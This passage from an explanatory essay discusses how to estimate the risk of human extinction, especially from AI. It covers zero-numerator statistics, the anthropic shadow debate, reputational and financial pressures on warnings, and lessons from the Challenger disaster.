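Humanity's survival is a much longer record, but of natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the chance of natural extinction below about 1 in 67,000 a year. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century, based on the longer history of the genus *Homo*. This is good evidence that natural causes are unlikely to wipe us out soon, but people had no advanced AI in any of those years except perhaps the last few.

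When the record is short, the answer also depends heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, considered a new drug for X-ray imaging that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the risk. But an older drug of the same kind had harmed 15 patients in 10,000. Using that figure as a starting point, they calculated an upper limit of 0.11 per cent, about a sixteenth as high.

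They became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 healthy babies had correctly tested negative. If false positives were impossible, she certainly had the disorder. If they occurred at the rule of three's upper limit, her chance of having it was less than 2 per cent. The best estimate from all the evidence was 5.3 per cent. Treating "never" as "impossible" was the least accurate approach, but the seemingly cautious upper limit also understated her risk.

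Freitas-Groff's figures for threatening inventions have the same weakness. They come from a standard formula that gives the next invention a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of causing human extinction after n inventions that didn't. With 7 earlier inventions the chance is about 6 per cent, and with 81 it is 0.6 per cent. No invention has caused human extinction, so the result depends entirely on the formula and on how many separate inventions someone counts in the history of technology.

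### The anthropic shadow

The lack of a past human extinction might also mislead, because nobody would have survived to record one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore underestimate the frequency of disasters deadly enough to wipe out observers. Their example is a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years and that humanity would have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

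Suppose 500 of 1,000 planets like ours have an eruption, and people survive on only 50 of those but on all of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, 50 have an eruption in their past, or 1 in 11. Inhabitants who took this as the chance of an eruption would underestimate the true chance, 1 in 2, by a factor of 5.5.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies similar reasoning to the Chicxulub asteroid impact. A much weaker impact might not have allowed humans to evolve, and a much stronger one might have prevented them from evolving. People could therefore expect the impact at that point in their past to fall within a narrow range of strengths.

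Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out part of the evidence, because long survival is a sign that deadly disasters are rare. To see how the two effects cancel, suppose a planet is either safe, with a 10 per cent chance of an eruption in each period, or dangerous, with a 50 per cent chance. As before, people survive one eruption in ten. The planet's inhabitants have lasted ten periods and find evidence of one eruption.

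- Life lasts ten periods 39 per cent of the time on a safe planet and 0.25 per cent of the time on a dangerous one. Survival therefore favours "safe" by about 154 to 1.
- Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely on a dangerous planet. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues identified.
- Dividing 154 by 3.9 gives odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of "safe".

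Someone who simply counted one eruption in ten periods, without thinking about survival at all, would also get 40 to 1.

Thomas also imagines a historian on Mars, who would have survived any eruption on Earth, so nobody could accuse her of survivorship bias. She would take Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth with the same information has no obvious reason to disagree with her.

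Thomas expects controversy over whether ordinary reasoning about chance still holds when the outcome affects how many observers exist. People who think an observer was bound to find a surviving planet will give survival less weight as evidence. But the Martian example strongly supports Thomas's view, and *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that the simple estimate is probably adequate, though it acknowledges that many clever people disagree.

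The choice of method affects the estimated risk. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's age to calculate that disasters able to destroy whole regions of space happen, on average, at most once every 2.5 billion years. Thomas's simpler method gives a more reassuring figure of once every 4.5 billion years.

The dispute hardly matters for asteroids, because astronomers can count the ones still in orbit. It also matters little for AI. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural disasters, which have a long record that the anthropic shadow might distort. The record for advanced AI covers only a few years, so it would be weak evidence even if it were unbiased.

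### Reputation, money and alarm

Price argues that scientists neglect some dangers because studying them can damage a career. In what he calls a "reputation trap", a subject gets a bad name, anyone who takes it seriously gets one too, and the people already working on it cannot repair its reputation because nobody respectable will listen to them. When he and others planned the Cambridge centre in 2012, they hoped to use the university's prestige to make the study of neglected risks respectable.

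Experiments support part of this. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 people in all. Participants were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large disasters because they feared blame if nothing happened. AI researchers showed the same reluctance. The reluctance was stronger when the danger was speculative or when nobody else was giving a warning. In one experiment, people rated their willingness to warn at 5.25 out of 7 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if they had to give their names. The difference is modest, but it would matter if only a few people had noticed a danger.

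But alarm can also bring rewards. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, points out that billionaires have paid for much of the research on human extinction. Elon Musk gave millions to Price's centre, and a charity funded by a founder of Facebook pledged more than $15 million to a similar institute at Oxford. Landau-Taylor adds that predictions of doom have a huge audience. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that fear of all-powerful machines helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

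Both pressures probably exist, but they affect different people. A junior researcher with an unusual worry has more to lose from speaking than the head of an institute that raises money to study extinction. The balance has also changed since 2012, when Price thought such subjects had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". In September 2026 Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic drew a huge audience. Because ridicule can discourage warnings and rewards can encourage them, the number of public warnings is a poor guide to the danger.

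Price separately argues that even doubtful warnings should be taken seriously, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimates that about one commercial flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and suggests that rate as a rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction still means an average of 800 deaths.

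This is a good reason to investigate a danger but a weaker reason to take drastic action, because false alarms can do harm too. Harper describes how British eugenicists used fear of extinction to promote control over who had children. In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics. Weak evidence would have been enough reason for scientists to examine that claim, but coercing people on the same evidence would have hurt many of them for nothing.

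### How AI differs from the historical cases

Cuvier, Bretz and the Alvarez team were trying to explain past events. Their evidence was in the ground, and doubters could look for more. AI researchers are trying to predict a future event, and even detailed study of current systems may leave them unsure how far the results apply to later ones. The asteroid programme also had to make predictions, but it could rely on a stable rate of impacts and on laws of motion that astronomers had tested for centuries.

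People would cause an AI catastrophe, so its probability depends on what they decide to do, including how they respond to predictions. An asteroid does not change course because someone has predicted an impact. Suppose two researchers agree that the risk is 20 per cent with poor safeguards and 2 per cent with good ones. If one thinks there is a 75 per cent chance of good safeguards and the other thinks there is a 25 per cent chance, their overall estimates will be 6.5 and 15.5 per cent. They differ only in what they expect governments and companies to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about estimates that rest on different assumptions about safeguards, institutions and misuse. Forecasts would be easier to compare if people stated the risk separately for each policy.

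The people building AI hold much of the evidence about it, including unreleased models and records of how they behave. In this respect the space shuttle *Challenger* is a closer comparison than asteroid impacts, because there too the people building the technology had the best evidence of the danger. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the shuttle's booster rockets, warned six months before the launch that the seals could fail. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The engineers had found the danger in time but lacked the authority to stop the launch, and all seven astronauts died.

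Price notes that the shuttle programme at least had institutions whose job was to weigh such warnings, and that AI had none in 2023. Government institutes and outside evaluators now do some of this work, but they still depend on companies for much of their access. A failure like the one at Thiokol could happen inside an AI company without outsiders learning of it beforehand.

Finally, scientists did not urgently need to correct their mistakes in the historical cases. Geologists argued about the origin of Meteor Crater for about 70 years, and their mistake put nobody in danger. If an AI catastrophe is possible, the only conclusive proof might be the catastrophe itself, so policymakers who wait for the kind of evidence that settled the Alvarez debate could act too late.

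The danger of waiting depends on how an AI catastrophe would unfold. If the first serious failure could be permanent, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, people would have to act on incomplete evidence. If AI spreads slowly and its failures start small, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have time to learn from accidents like the break-ins of 2026.
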